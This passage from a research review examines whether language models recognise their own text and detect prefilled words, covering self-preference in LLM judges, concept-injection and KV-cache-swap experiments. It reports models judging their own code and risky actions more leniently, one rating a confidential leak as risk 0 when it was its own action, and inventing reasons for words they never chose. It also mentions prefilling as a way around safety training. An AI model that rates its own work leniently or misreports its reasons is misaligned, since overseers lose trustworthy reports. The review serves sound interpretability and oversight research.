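Naming the author from a list is even harder. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to identify which of the ten had written each text. They were right about 10% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random guessing. With 500-word texts, 97.7% of the guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning associated good prose with those families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out as the author, giving the reason that GPT-5 had not been released.

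A model's activations may contain more information about authorship than its answers reveal. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of four models as each read short news summaries. It separated the model's own summaries from human ones almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.98), even without the original article in the context. But because all the other summaries were written by humans, the classifier may have learned to recognise AI text in general. It also had labelled examples, which a model usually lacks when asked who wrote a text.

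### Familiar words and the "self" vector

Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a text fits a model's predictions. It is the exponential of the average surprise over the $T$ tokens of the text:

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a pick from four equally likely options. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a model that simply rated low-perplexity text higher would favour its own work without recognising it as its own.

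Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that models rate their own answers too highly because those answers have low perplexity for them. GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get GPT-4's perplexities, so the explanation remains untested on that model, which had the largest bias. They tested six open models instead. Most of these favoured low-perplexity answers, and in four of the six, whether the answer was the judge's own made no clear difference.

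Later work suggests that familiarity explains only part of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only outputs in the lowest quarter of perplexity for the judge. Judges still favoured their own code by a ratio of 1.48, but on health questions the ratio was 1.03, which is almost no preference.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) kept the output fixed and changed only the label that named its author. Outputs that the judge had produced scored 5.16 on average with a "self" label and 4.60 with an "other" label. Outputs from other sources scored 5.09 and 4.52, respectively. Changing the label shifted the average score by more than half a point, while actual authorship shifted it by less than a tenth. Perplexity can't explain the label's effect, because the output was the same under both labels.

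Perplexity also explains little about how a model answers when asked directly whether it wrote a text. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) gave the model the opening of a text followed by either its own continuation or the real one. Its own continuation had lower perplexity in 99% of pairs, so relying on perplexity would have made it right nearly every time. But it gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own continuation in only 65.8% of pairs. The correlation between perplexity and the model's choices was never above 0.16 in any of their tests. G. and Lindsey suggest that this result is compatible with Wataoka's, because in their experiments explicit reports used a different mechanism from the model's response to surprise.

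Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned what its own writing looks like during post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The base model, which has not been through those stages, performed at chance. But when they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the chat model lost most of its ability to tell its own text from other chat models' text, though it could still tell its own text from human text.

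They also found a direction in the activations that controls these claims. They recorded activations after texts that the model had correctly attributed to itself or to someone else, and took the average difference between the two groups. Adding this vector around layer 16 made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them. Removing the vector cut the share of texts it claimed from about 50% to under 30%. Adding the vector only at the tokens of the text being judged, and not at the position of the answer, was enough to make the model claim the text. With the vector added, the model claimed to have written a news report about election lawsuits.

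The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector seems to measure how much a text resembles an assistant's reply, which the model apparently uses to judge whether it wrote the text. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) also links the recognition signals to the Assistant character that post-training shapes.

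Training can teach a model to recognise another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, to say that it had written text by Qwen 3.0 30B. When it later ranked answers from several models, it placed Qwen's 1.14 positions higher than it had before this training.

### Rating an action in one's own turn

All this concerns text without its original context. A coding agent reviewing a patch it has just written still has that context, and the patch is in its own turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) compares how ten models rate the same patch or action when it appears in a user's message and when it appears in the model's own earlier turn.

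Models judged code and actions more leniently when these appeared in their own turns. When patches appeared in a user's message, the models' ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed the software's tests from those that failed (AUROC 0.99). AUROC fell to 0.92 when a model rated its own patch from an earlier turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply, mostly because failing patches received higher ratings. In simulated office work, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

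The effect depended on who had actually written the text. When another model's patches were placed in the rater's own turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99. On a fixed set of essays, none of which the model had just written, seven of the ten models rated an essay more harshly when it appeared as their own. Stating the author in words usually changed ratings by less than half a point out of ten. This conflicts with the study of self- and other-labels, and no experiment has yet established why. Labels may just affect code and security ratings less.

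Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answer "in some way". Shared blind spots can't explain the leniency, because a model that fails to see its own bug should also miss it in a user's message. But the model doesn't seem to need the exact states that produced the patch. For models that reason before answering, the researchers put back the patch without the hidden reasoning, and the bias remained even though the cached states were different. The bias could also arise without the model recognising authorship, if its ratings rise with how well a patch fits its predictions. A patch in the model's own turn follows the request that led to it, so it fits unusually well, while another model's patch would fit less well.

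### More confident on its own text

G. and Lindsey measured the effect of fit more directly, using the entropy of the next-token prediction. Entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text from elsewhere.

A ratio that large needs careful interpretation when the other text comes from the web. A chat reply has an assistant's formatting and polite, orderly prose, and it follows a question that narrows what comes next. A web passage might be a forum argument or a list of prices. Any of these differences could make a model more confident on the chat reply, whoever wrote it.

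Comparing several models' replies to the same questions removes most of this problem. G. and Lindsey had five models read one another's replies, and every model was most confident on its own. If some replies had just been easier to predict, all five would have been most confident on the same ones. The entropy gap between other models' replies and a model's own was near zero for models with 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) for models with 70 billion. A gap of 0.1 nats is like having about 11% more equally likely options at each step, and 0.4 nats is like having 49% more. This is much smaller than the three- to fourfold ratio. G. and Lindsey also acknowledge that the models they tested were well behind the current frontier.

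They then followed the effect through the training stages of OLMo-3, a family of open models. After pretraining on a fixed body of text, these models are trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). These two stages were enough to produce some of the effect. This fits poorly with G. and Lindsey's argument about incentives, because the model doesn't learn from its own replies in either stage. They call the result surprising and suggest a feedback loop as one explanation. Training makes the model more confident on assistant-style text, so its own replies contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes it more confident still. DPO may also spread the effect to text outside the assistant's turn.

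This loop can occur without the model identifying the text as its own, but only if low surprise at one token leads to a more confident prediction at the next.

### From surprise to the next prediction

To test that step, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context and recorded the entropy $H$ of the model's prediction. They added one token, chosen by its rank in that prediction, and recorded the entropy $H'$ of the next prediction. In one context the most likely token was "were", and the alternatives included "lived" and the less likely "built". With $S$ for the surprise of the added token, the results roughly followed a straight line:

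$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

Multiplying by $H$ gives $H' \approx H + a(S-H) + \beta H$. Here $a$ measures how strongly the model responds to a token that is more surprising than expected, and $\beta$ is the change from $H$ to $H'$, as a fraction of $H$, when the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

The table illustrates this with the invented values $H = 2$ nats, $a = 0.3$, and $\beta$ either 0 or −0.4.

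| Probability of the added token | Surprise $S$ | Next entropy if $\beta = 0$ | Next entropy if $\beta = -0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.135 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.0067 | 5.0 | 2.90 | 2.10 |

In the real data, $a$ was similar for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in a chat, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. A base model has never had replies of its own to recognise, so this sensitivity can't come from learning to recognise them. It is more likely part of ordinary prediction, since an odd word often means that the text will continue in an unexpected way.

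Only $\beta$ set the chat condition apart. It was strongly negative there and near zero in the other two, so in a chat the model became more confident even after a token that was no less surprising than expected. This may not be a general feature of text the model wrote itself, because all the chat measurements were made at the very start of the reply, where the first word may settle much of the rest. The drop also can't repeat at every token. On a model's own text, $S$ equals $H$ on average, so each token would multiply the expected entropy by $1+\beta$. With the invented value of −0.4, an entropy of 2 nats would fall to about 0.01 after ten tokens, leaving the model almost no choice about what to write.

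G. and Lindsey also changed the surprise signal inside the model. They grouped activations by how surprising the latest token had been, averaged each group, and pushed the model's activations towards a chosen group's average. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. When they grouped activations by the entropy of the coming prediction instead, steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. The model's confidence therefore depends on its representation of surprise, while its representation of entropy seems to be mostly a by-product.

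Registering surprise requires some comparison between the token and the model's prediction, similar to the one that prefill detection would need. But the surprise groups were already in order at layer 21 of 80, where attention can't yet reach the finished prediction. The signal at that layer must come from an early version of the prediction or from cruder clues, such as how rare the word is.

The researchers also chose every added token, so the experiments never varied who had chosen it. A model that responds only to how surprising a token is will treat a well-fitting token from someone else the same way as its own.

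A model that treats its own confidence as a sign of authorship can mistake inserted text for its own. In the earlier example, the inserter always supplies the top token, which has a probability of one half. Suppose that many unlikely tokens share the rest. Each inserted token then has a surprise of 0.69 nats, which is less than the entropy, so by the fitted relation the model becomes more confident than it would be, on average, after its own samples. Ten such tokens in a row are strong evidence of insertion, but they would make this model more certain that it had written them.

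## Changing earlier activations while the text stays the same

Lindsey's experiment with "bread", which Anthropic published in October 2025, keeps every word fixed and changes what the model computed before the prefill.

### How the experiment works

The prompt starts with "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below." It tells the model to answer immediately and gives a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." Lindsey then fills in the model's reply with a randomly chosen word and asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. The Claude models usually apologise.

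In the main condition, the software also adds a vector for the prefilled word to the residual stream at the tokens of the sentence, but not at the reply or the follow-up question. It does this as the model processes the sentence, before the model reaches the prefilled word, although Lindsey describes the concept as injected "retroactively". The altered keys and values then stay in the cache.

To make the vector for a word $w$, Lindsey asked the model "Tell me about $w$." and recorded the activations $h_w$ at the last token before its reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average over 100 baseline words $b$ in the same request:

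$$v_w = h_w - \frac{1}{100}\sum_b h_b$$

The subtraction removes whatever all such requests have in common. Lindsey added each vector at the layer it came from, with strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and repeated this at layers spread evenly through the model.

The test used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word. A few pairs could fit by chance, such as "oceans" after a line about waves on a rocky shore, so even a good detector would accept some. The apology rate is the share of replies in which the model disowned the word. Claude Sonnet 4 judged this from at most the first 20 tokens of each reply. A reply that claimed the word and then retracted the claim did not count as an apology.

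Strong injections can garble a model's replies. The judge had to answer yes or no to whether the model claimed it had meant the word, so it would probably have counted a garbled reply as an apology. That would make the effect look smaller.

Opus 4.1 apologised less often with the matching vector. The drop was significant within a range of layers and was largest slightly past the middle of the model. Lindsey plots the apology rates but does not give the numbers.

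The comparison covers nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, all now more than a year old. For each model, Lindsey took the largest drop in apology rate across all layers and injection strengths. The baseline was the apology rate with no injection or with an unrelated vector, whichever was lower. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the other models showed smaller ones.

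The smaller drops may be noise, because Lindsey picked the best setting for each model. Suppose a model apologised 90% of the time regardless of the injection. If 100 settings were tested with 50 trials each, at least one would probably show an apology rate about ten points lower by chance. The Opus 4.1 result is more convincing because the effect appears across a range of layers.

### What the controls exclude

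Adding any vector to a model's activations might make it less sure that the word was an accident. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that tests concept injection on open-weight models, attributes shifts in the models' yes-or-no answers to how confident they were beforehand. To test for a general effect like this, Lindsey also injected vectors for random other words. The matching vector reduced apologies more, so the effect can't come only from a general disturbance and must depend partly on how the vector relates to the prefilled word.

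Alternatively, the model might agree that it meant "bread" because the concept of bread is active while it answers. Lindsey tested this by adding the vector at the follow-up question instead of at the sentence. This put the concept closer to the answer but did not reduce apologies in the same way, so the concept has to be present before the prefilled word to have that effect.

This still leaves open what the concept changes. A vector applied to the question comes too late to affect how the model processes "bread" itself, so the result is consistent with either a stored judgement of fit or a stored prediction.

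Lindsey also checked whether the injection had overwritten the sentence. In separate runs with the same kind of injection, the model had to repeat the sentence, and a run counted as correct only if the reply contained it exactly. Opus 4.1 could do this at moderate strengths in a range of layers, so it had not mistaken the sentence for one containing the word "bread".

But a model can copy a sentence correctly and still represent its meaning differently. A vector added after layer 30 leaves the keys and values of layers 1 to 30 unchanged, and copying could rely on those alone. The later layers might represent the crooked painting as related to bread.

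All three conditions in the main comparison used prefilled words, so they don't show how often Claude would stand by a word it had chosen itself. Nguyen and colleagues found that some open-weight models disown most of their natural answers too. The default apologies are therefore poor evidence that Claude can tell its own words from inserted ones. This doesn't affect the drop in apologies, which is a difference between prefilled cases.

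### Injected thoughts and written text

Lindsey ran a companion test with the same sentences and vectors but no prefill. One prompt asked what word the model thought about when it read the sentence, and another asked it to repeat the sentence. Lindsey again injected the vector only at the sentence's tokens. A pair of replies counted as a success if the model named a word related to the injected concept in the first and copied the sentence exactly in the second. Sonnet 4 checked the named word by matching it to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time on that part.

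All the models did substantially better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey left out versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trained not to refuse requests, because they did not answer in the required format. Opus 4.1 performed best when the vector was about two thirds of the way through the model.

The result shows that a later answer can draw on information that was in the sentence's stored states but never in the text, and that the question determines whether the model uses it. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since middle and late layers are known to hold more abstract information than the words themselves. The model may use attention heads that read early layers when told to repeat the line, and heads that read later layers when asked about thoughts. The two kinds of information could also be in the same layers but along different directions. The result depended on the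 wording, and dropping "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse.

A model can name the word without recognising that it has a thought. A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread", and here the prompt asked for a word. Lindsey raises this problem for two similar prompts, including "What are you thinking about?", where an impulse to mention the concept would be enough to produce the answer.

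Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, measured that impulse separately in models that take images as well as text. They showed Gemma-3-27B a plain grey image and injected a concept while it replied. When asked what it saw and what word first came to mind, the model gave the concept's exact name as that word in 3.3% of trials. When asked instead what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought, it gave the exact name in 31.3%. In four of the five other models, asking about injected thoughts produced the right word less often than asking for the first word that came to mind. The fifth did not follow the format for that question. So a "thought" that a model names in Lindsey's companion test could be ordinary steering, at least in some models.

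Gemma also had trouble distinguishing thoughts from image content. In 22.7% of trials, separate from those in which it identified the concept as a thought, it reported the concept as visible in the blank image. At double the injection strength, this rose to 51%. When the prompt left out a sentence explaining that an injected thought is separate from the image, Gemma reported the concept as visible in 65% of trials. The models in Lindsey's test could still copy the text, but this doesn't show that they could identify whether the thought or the text had come from outside.

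### Attention heads that could do the comparison

To explain the change in apologies, Lindsey proposes a circuit that compares the word in the model's turn with earlier activations. Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads", a kind of attention head that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues discussed in 2025, might do this. The head's query would represent the word that appeared, and its key would represent the word the model was going to say. Since attention scores are dot products of queries and keys, the score would be high when the two match.

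An idealised head shows how this could work. Suppose each word $w$ has its own direction $e_w$ of length one, at right angles to all the others. Suppose the key holds every possible next word, weighted by its predicted probability $p(w)$, and the query holds the word $x$ that actually appeared. Then

$$q \cdot k = e_x \cdot \sum_w p(w)\, e_w = p(x)$$

The score is exactly the probability needed to detect inserted words. Real models have more words than perpendicular directions, so a real head would only approximate it.

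If $\alpha e_{\text{bread}}$ is added to the key, the score for "bread" becomes $p(\text{bread}) + \alpha$, even if the model's prediction has not changed. A head like this would register a match whenever the states it read contained something about bread, whether or not the model had been about to say the word.

Lindsey presents all this as speculation and did not look for such heads in Claude. But there is reason to expect some such comparison, because information about how likely the latest token was helps a model predict the next one. It is also useful in chat models, because developers train them to resist prefills, a common way to get around their safety training.

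Even if Lindsey is right about the heads, their output might involve very little self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues argue that a model's report can depend on hidden states without the model representing those states as its own. Their example is a rule that produces a report of an alteration whenever the size of the activations passes a threshold. The reports could be reliable even if the model monitors nothing as its own state. Similarly, a high score from a concordance head could lead the model to say "I meant to say that" without the model representing an intention.

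### Why the effective layer is earlier

In Opus 4.1, injection slightly past halfway through the model's layers had the largest effect on apologies. Injection two thirds of the way through was not effective, although it worked best in both the companion test and a separate test of whether the model notices an injected thought. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for these tasks, even though the prefill test and the companion test use nearly the same prompt.

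One possible explanation is the order of the layers. Suppose a model has 60 layers and the heads that make the comparison are in layers 34 to 38. Adding a vector to the sentence's activations after layer 32 changes the keys that those heads read. Adding it after layer 40 changes only the keys in later layers, so it can't affect the comparison. It can still affect which word the model produces, through the remaining 20 layers.

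This is a problem for the idea that the model looks up its finished prediction. With the vector injected at the two-thirds layer, Opus 4.1 often answers with the injected word when it is free to reply, so its prediction there must favour that word. But when Lindsey filled in the word and injected the vector at the same layer, the model still apologised. If it had looked up its finished prediction, it should have found a match.

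The two tests may not be fully comparable, since the best strength could differ between them. Still, the layer results suggest that the model's verdict depends on something that forms around the middle of the network. This could be an early version of the prediction or a representation of what the sentence is about.

### Recall or a changed reading

Lindsey argues that Opus 4 and 4.1 refer back to cached predictions, which Lindsey calls the model's prior "intentions". The experiment rules out re-reading alone as the explanation, because the transcript is the same with and without the injection.

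The experiment doesn't establish that the model recalled a prediction. The model makes that prediction at the last token before its reply. Lindsey's injection changed the stored states of the sentence instead, so it could affect the prediction only through them. Those altered states are still in the cache when the follow-up question arrives. A model that ignored its old prediction and worked out again which word the sentence suggests would also get "bread" and say that it had meant that word.

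That verdict would even be reasonable if the injection had made the word a likely reply. A perfect detector would then identify the word as the model's own, whether it retrieved the higher probability from earlier or recalculated it.

It is also unclear whether the vector represents an intention to say "bread". Lindsey considers it well suited to imitating an intention because it comes from a moment when the model was about to talk about the word. But the model was also about to talk about something in the 100 baseline requests, so the subtraction removes much of what those moments share. The remainder is whatever distinguished "bread" from the other words, including the fact that the user had just mentioned it.

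One could test this with a vector from a prompt that mentions bread but asks about rivers. If that vector reduced apologies just as much, the topic alone would be enough to explain the effect, and one wouldn't need to suppose that the model had detected a plan. A simpler test would be to leave the activations unchanged and have the user talk about a bakery before giving the line about the painting.

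Lindsey also concedes that the injected vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one. Each experiment used only one or a few prompt templates, and the results could depend heavily on the wording. Models never encounter injected vectors in training, so their responses may be weak evidence of what they do in ordinary use. Lindsey describes the abilities as highly unreliable and says that the mechanisms could be shallow and narrow. G. and Lindsey later replaced one prompt's stored states with another's, which avoids made-up vectors.

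A stricter version of the experiment would restore part of the cache before asking the question. Researchers could inject "bread" at the sentence, let the model process the prefilled word, and then put the sentence's original keys and values back. If the model still answered that the word was its own, the answer would have to depend on something stored after the sentence, either the model's prediction or an assessment of whether the word fit. Researchers could also keep the sentence's altered keys and values and restore everything after them. If the model then gave the same answer, the changed representation of the sentence would be enough to explain it.

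### Reasons for a word the model didn't choose

When Opus 4.1 claimed an injected word as its own, it also explained why the word had come to mind. Lindsey shows two such replies. In the "bread" case, the model tried to connect the word to the sentence, found its explanation bizarre and backed down. In the other, the explanation was plausible enough for the model to state it confidently.

Neither explanation could be correct, since Lindsey had chosen and inserted the word. The model resembled Johansson's participants, who explained why they had preferred a photograph they had rejected. In the model's case, the researchers also know that the injected vector helped cause the claim, but the explanation cited some link between the word and the sentence instead.

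A detailed account of a plan is therefore no evidence that the model remembered one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which did not alter the model's activations, Claude Opus 4.5 invented similar reasons for made-up earlier replies. It is unclear how often injection leads to such invented explanations. Lindsey's two examples are individual transcripts, and replies in the 50-pair runs were at most 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for an explanation.

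### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original, text-only prefill experiment. As Singh and colleagues point out, researchers outside Anthropic can't run it on the same Claude model because they have no access to its internals. But Lindsey published the prompts, sentences and word lists, so others could try it on an open-weight model. Most follow-up studies have instead looked at whether models notice an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a similar method to the prefill experiment. They removed the injection before asking their question, leaving only its traces in the cache, but they asked about the injection itself and not about an intended word.

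The closest published test, a short one by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, found no such effect. They showed Gemma-3-27B a picture of an object, asked what the main object was, and prefilled the answer. Then they asked whether the model had intended that answer. Without injection, it accepted the right object in 97% of trials and rejected an unrelated one in 99%. Injecting the unrelated object's vector before the prefilled word raised acceptance of that object to at most 1.3%. Injecting it at the image tokens had no larger effect.

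The researchers think the model judged the answer mainly by whether it agreed with the picture. Lindsey asked for whatever word came to mind, so no answer was wrong. A question about a picture has a correct answer, and the model may have treated "did you intend this?" as "is this right?". An injected vector would then have to make the model doubt what it saw.

The same study suggests that a model's answer is hard to shift this way when the question has only two possible answers. When the researchers injected an absent object's visual vector at the image tokens, Gemma mentioned that object in 87% of its captions for real photographs. But when they asked whether the object was there, Gemma said yes in only 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 7% without injection, and unrelated vectors had a similar effect. The question about intention also has two possible answers, so the model's answer to it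 may be just as hard to shift.

The choice of layers could also matter. The Gemma experiment injected vectors before the prefilled word at layers 29 and 37 of 62, or 47% and 60% of the way through. In Opus 4.1, the effect peaked between those depths and covered only a limited range, so an injection at layer 33 might have worked even though these did not. Gemma's result therefore does not clearly contradict Lindsey's, but it does not support the idea that the effect is general.

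## Swapping the stored context behind an answer

A model can recall an intention only if it formed one, and the evidence on how often language models do is mixed.

### A secret that nobody chose

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of twenty questions to make their case. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never settled on an object and only kept its answers consistent with one another. They add that a model could settle on one by writing its choice down in a hidden monologue.

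Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tried a similar game on two open models, which had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then has the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so that state can't represent option 3 in one run and option 8 in another. When asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. But when Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the context beforehand, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

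This also affects how to interpret *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). After every turn of a guessing game, Luo and colleagues used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model which target it had selected. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns when the targets were numbers, even at temperature zero. They interpret this as drift in an internal belief. Shkolnikov replies that each question follows a longer transcript than the last, so the model may be making up a new answer each time.

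Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had a number and answered honestly, the ten probabilities of "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05. This doesn't prove that the models had no stored number, since a model might store one and not use it when answering. Contradictions in a longer game are even weaker evidence that nothing was stored. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, but it also contradicted itself in 79% of games when the researchers told it the object at every step.

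*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) goes further and offers a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation cannot both leave its secret word undetermined and answer consistently with it. The proof assumes that either of two words could be the true secret after the same transcript. A model that always picked "rabbit" for Hangman would break that assumption. It could answer every guess correctly, and the player still couldn't work out the word from the early replies.

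Until a token records a choice, a model can't have made one that varies between runs. At the start of an answer, the only kind of plan it can recall is a leaning produced by the prompt, though that leaning can be strong.

### Plans that shape the words before them

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, leaned towards particular rhymes before it wrote the second line of a couplet. They gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

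When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool misses some plans.

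Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for the same thing in 23 open models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over questions that suggest one noun, did the same for questions that suggest another, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at a single token, such as the question mark, could change both the answer and the "a" or "an" before it. They found planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

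Having a plan is different from being able to report it. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on models' activations at the prompt, before the models had written anything. The classifiers could predict, better than chance, which animal a model would put in a story or how long its reply would be. When asked to estimate the length themselves, the models were much less accurate than the classifiers. The comparison is a little unfair, because asking for an estimate changes the prompt. Dong and colleagues also leave open whether the models use this information when they write.

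Some choices take shape while the model is answering. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) gave models two documents that supported different answers and tested when the models' activations showed which document they would follow. In a Qwen model, the choice was hard to read at the end of the prompt but almost perfectly readable (AUROC 0.994) as the model produced the answer.

### One food or many

G. and Lindsey tested plans about what to discuss, using eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt leaves the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other names it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). They sampled 50 replies to each open prompt from a chat model and from its base model. In all eight domains, the chat model produced fewer distinct topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies.

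They conclude that the chat model commits to a topic before its first token. Counting topics shows that the prompt leaves the model with a strong leaning, but it can't show when the model chooses. A model might begin "The food I've chosen is" and choose the food only when it reaches that word. If the 50 replies include both pizza and sushi, the state before the reply can't have contained the choice between them, since all 50 started from the same state.

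To test replies that go against that leaning, G. and Lindsey took the opening of the model's own reply to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed it after each prompt in the pair. They measured the entropy of the model's predictions over about the next 300 tokens. In every domain, the chat model's entropy was higher after the open prompt, where the opening presumably went against its plan. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the abstract and figure match the result given here.) The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because "Haggis is" narrows an otherwise open question.

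A broken plan would explain the chat model's result, but so might the difference in prompts, since "Describe haggis" may give the model clearer instructions for the rest of the reply. The base model's reversal doesn't rule this out, because base models rely less on instructions. A better test would keep the open prompt and compare "Haggis is" with an equally abrupt opening about the model's favourite food.

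### The haggis experiment

In the next experiment, a system prompt told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. The model had to answer the user's question, check its answer for signs of this, such as an abrupt change of style, and finish with "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

G. and Lindsey first tried to make the model disown an answer it had written freely. Suppose it had picked pizza:

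1. The model reads "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and writes about pizza. Left alone, it correctly says that nobody prefilled the answer.
2. The researchers run "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting" through the same model and keep the keys and values for the tokens of the question.
3. They put these into the first conversation's KV cache in place of the entries for the original question. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so the entries line up.
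4. The model continues. The transcript still contains "Think of a food", but when attention reads the question, it finds entries computed from "Describe haggis". The model now says that its answer was prefilled.

The swap worked in all 8 domains by a lenient standard, which counts a domain as a success if any choice of when to make the swap works. Swapping from the first generated token worked in only 5, possibly because such an early swap also pulls the answer itself towards haggis, which removes the conflict.

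In the reverse test, they gave the model the open question with an answer that began "Haggis is", which the model correctly reported as prefilled. They then swapped in the entries for "Describe haggis". They used the five domains in which prefills of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. Before the swap, the probability of the "prefilled" verdict ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 for chemical elements, where the inserted answer was about mercury.

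The experiment is small, with one model and one pair of prompts per domain, but the changes in probability are large and go in both directions. The second swap made the model's responses more trusting, which should not have happened if tampering with the cache simply made them more suspicious.

### Why the swap works after the answer is finished

The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer and started its analysis, with words such as "Now let me". The model reads the cache again for each new token, so it reads the replaced question while writing the analysis. The cache entries for the answer are still those computed with the original question in context.

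This rules out a simple account in which the model notices a mismatch while processing the opening, stores that judgement and later reports it, because a late swap leaves any such judgement in place. The model must have made the comparison behind its verdict, or repeated it, after the swap. G. and Lindsey say the comparison happens on demand, just before the verdict.

The late swap also fits poorly with the idea that the model looks up its finished prediction. In Llama's chat format, marker tokens separate the user's question from the reply, and the model predicts the reply's first word at the last of these. As G. and Lindsey describe the swap, it replaced only the entries for the user's tokens. The markers' entries would still have held what the model computed about its reply to "Think of a food", including most of what went into that prediction. The verdict still followed the swapped-in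 question. If the model consulted a stored plan, that plan was probably stored in the entries for the question's tokens.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the verdict uses the internal representation of surprise that affects the model's confidence. At each layer, they computed the output of attention with the original question's entries ($o$) and with the swapped ones ($o'$), and split the difference in two:

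$$o' - o = P(o' - o) + (I - P)(o' - o)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the directions for surprise and entropy, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. When they added only the first part to $o$, the verdict stayed the same as without a swap, but adding only the second part had the full effect of the swap. They conclude that explicit reports of prefilling use a different mechanism from the response to surprise.

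The split controls only what the model picks up from the question's tokens. This is presumably something like "haggis" rather than a level of surprise, so it probably lies outside the surprise directions. Later layers could still compare it with the answer and produce a new surprise signal. To rule this out, the researchers would have to block the surprise directions in the residual stream throughout the analysis.

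The timing of the swap is better evidence that there are two mechanisms, because a late swap changes the verdict without changing how surprising any word of the answer was when the model first processed it.

### An intention or a different question

G. and Lindsey interpret the question's tokens as storing what the model intends to talk about, which the model then compares with its answer. But the swapped entries also encode a different question, so after the first swap the model appears to have been asked to describe haggis and to have written about pizza. It could conclude from this mismatch, without consulting any plan, that someone had tampered with the answer. After the second swap, it appears to have been asked to describe haggis and to have done so, which leaves no mismatch to report.

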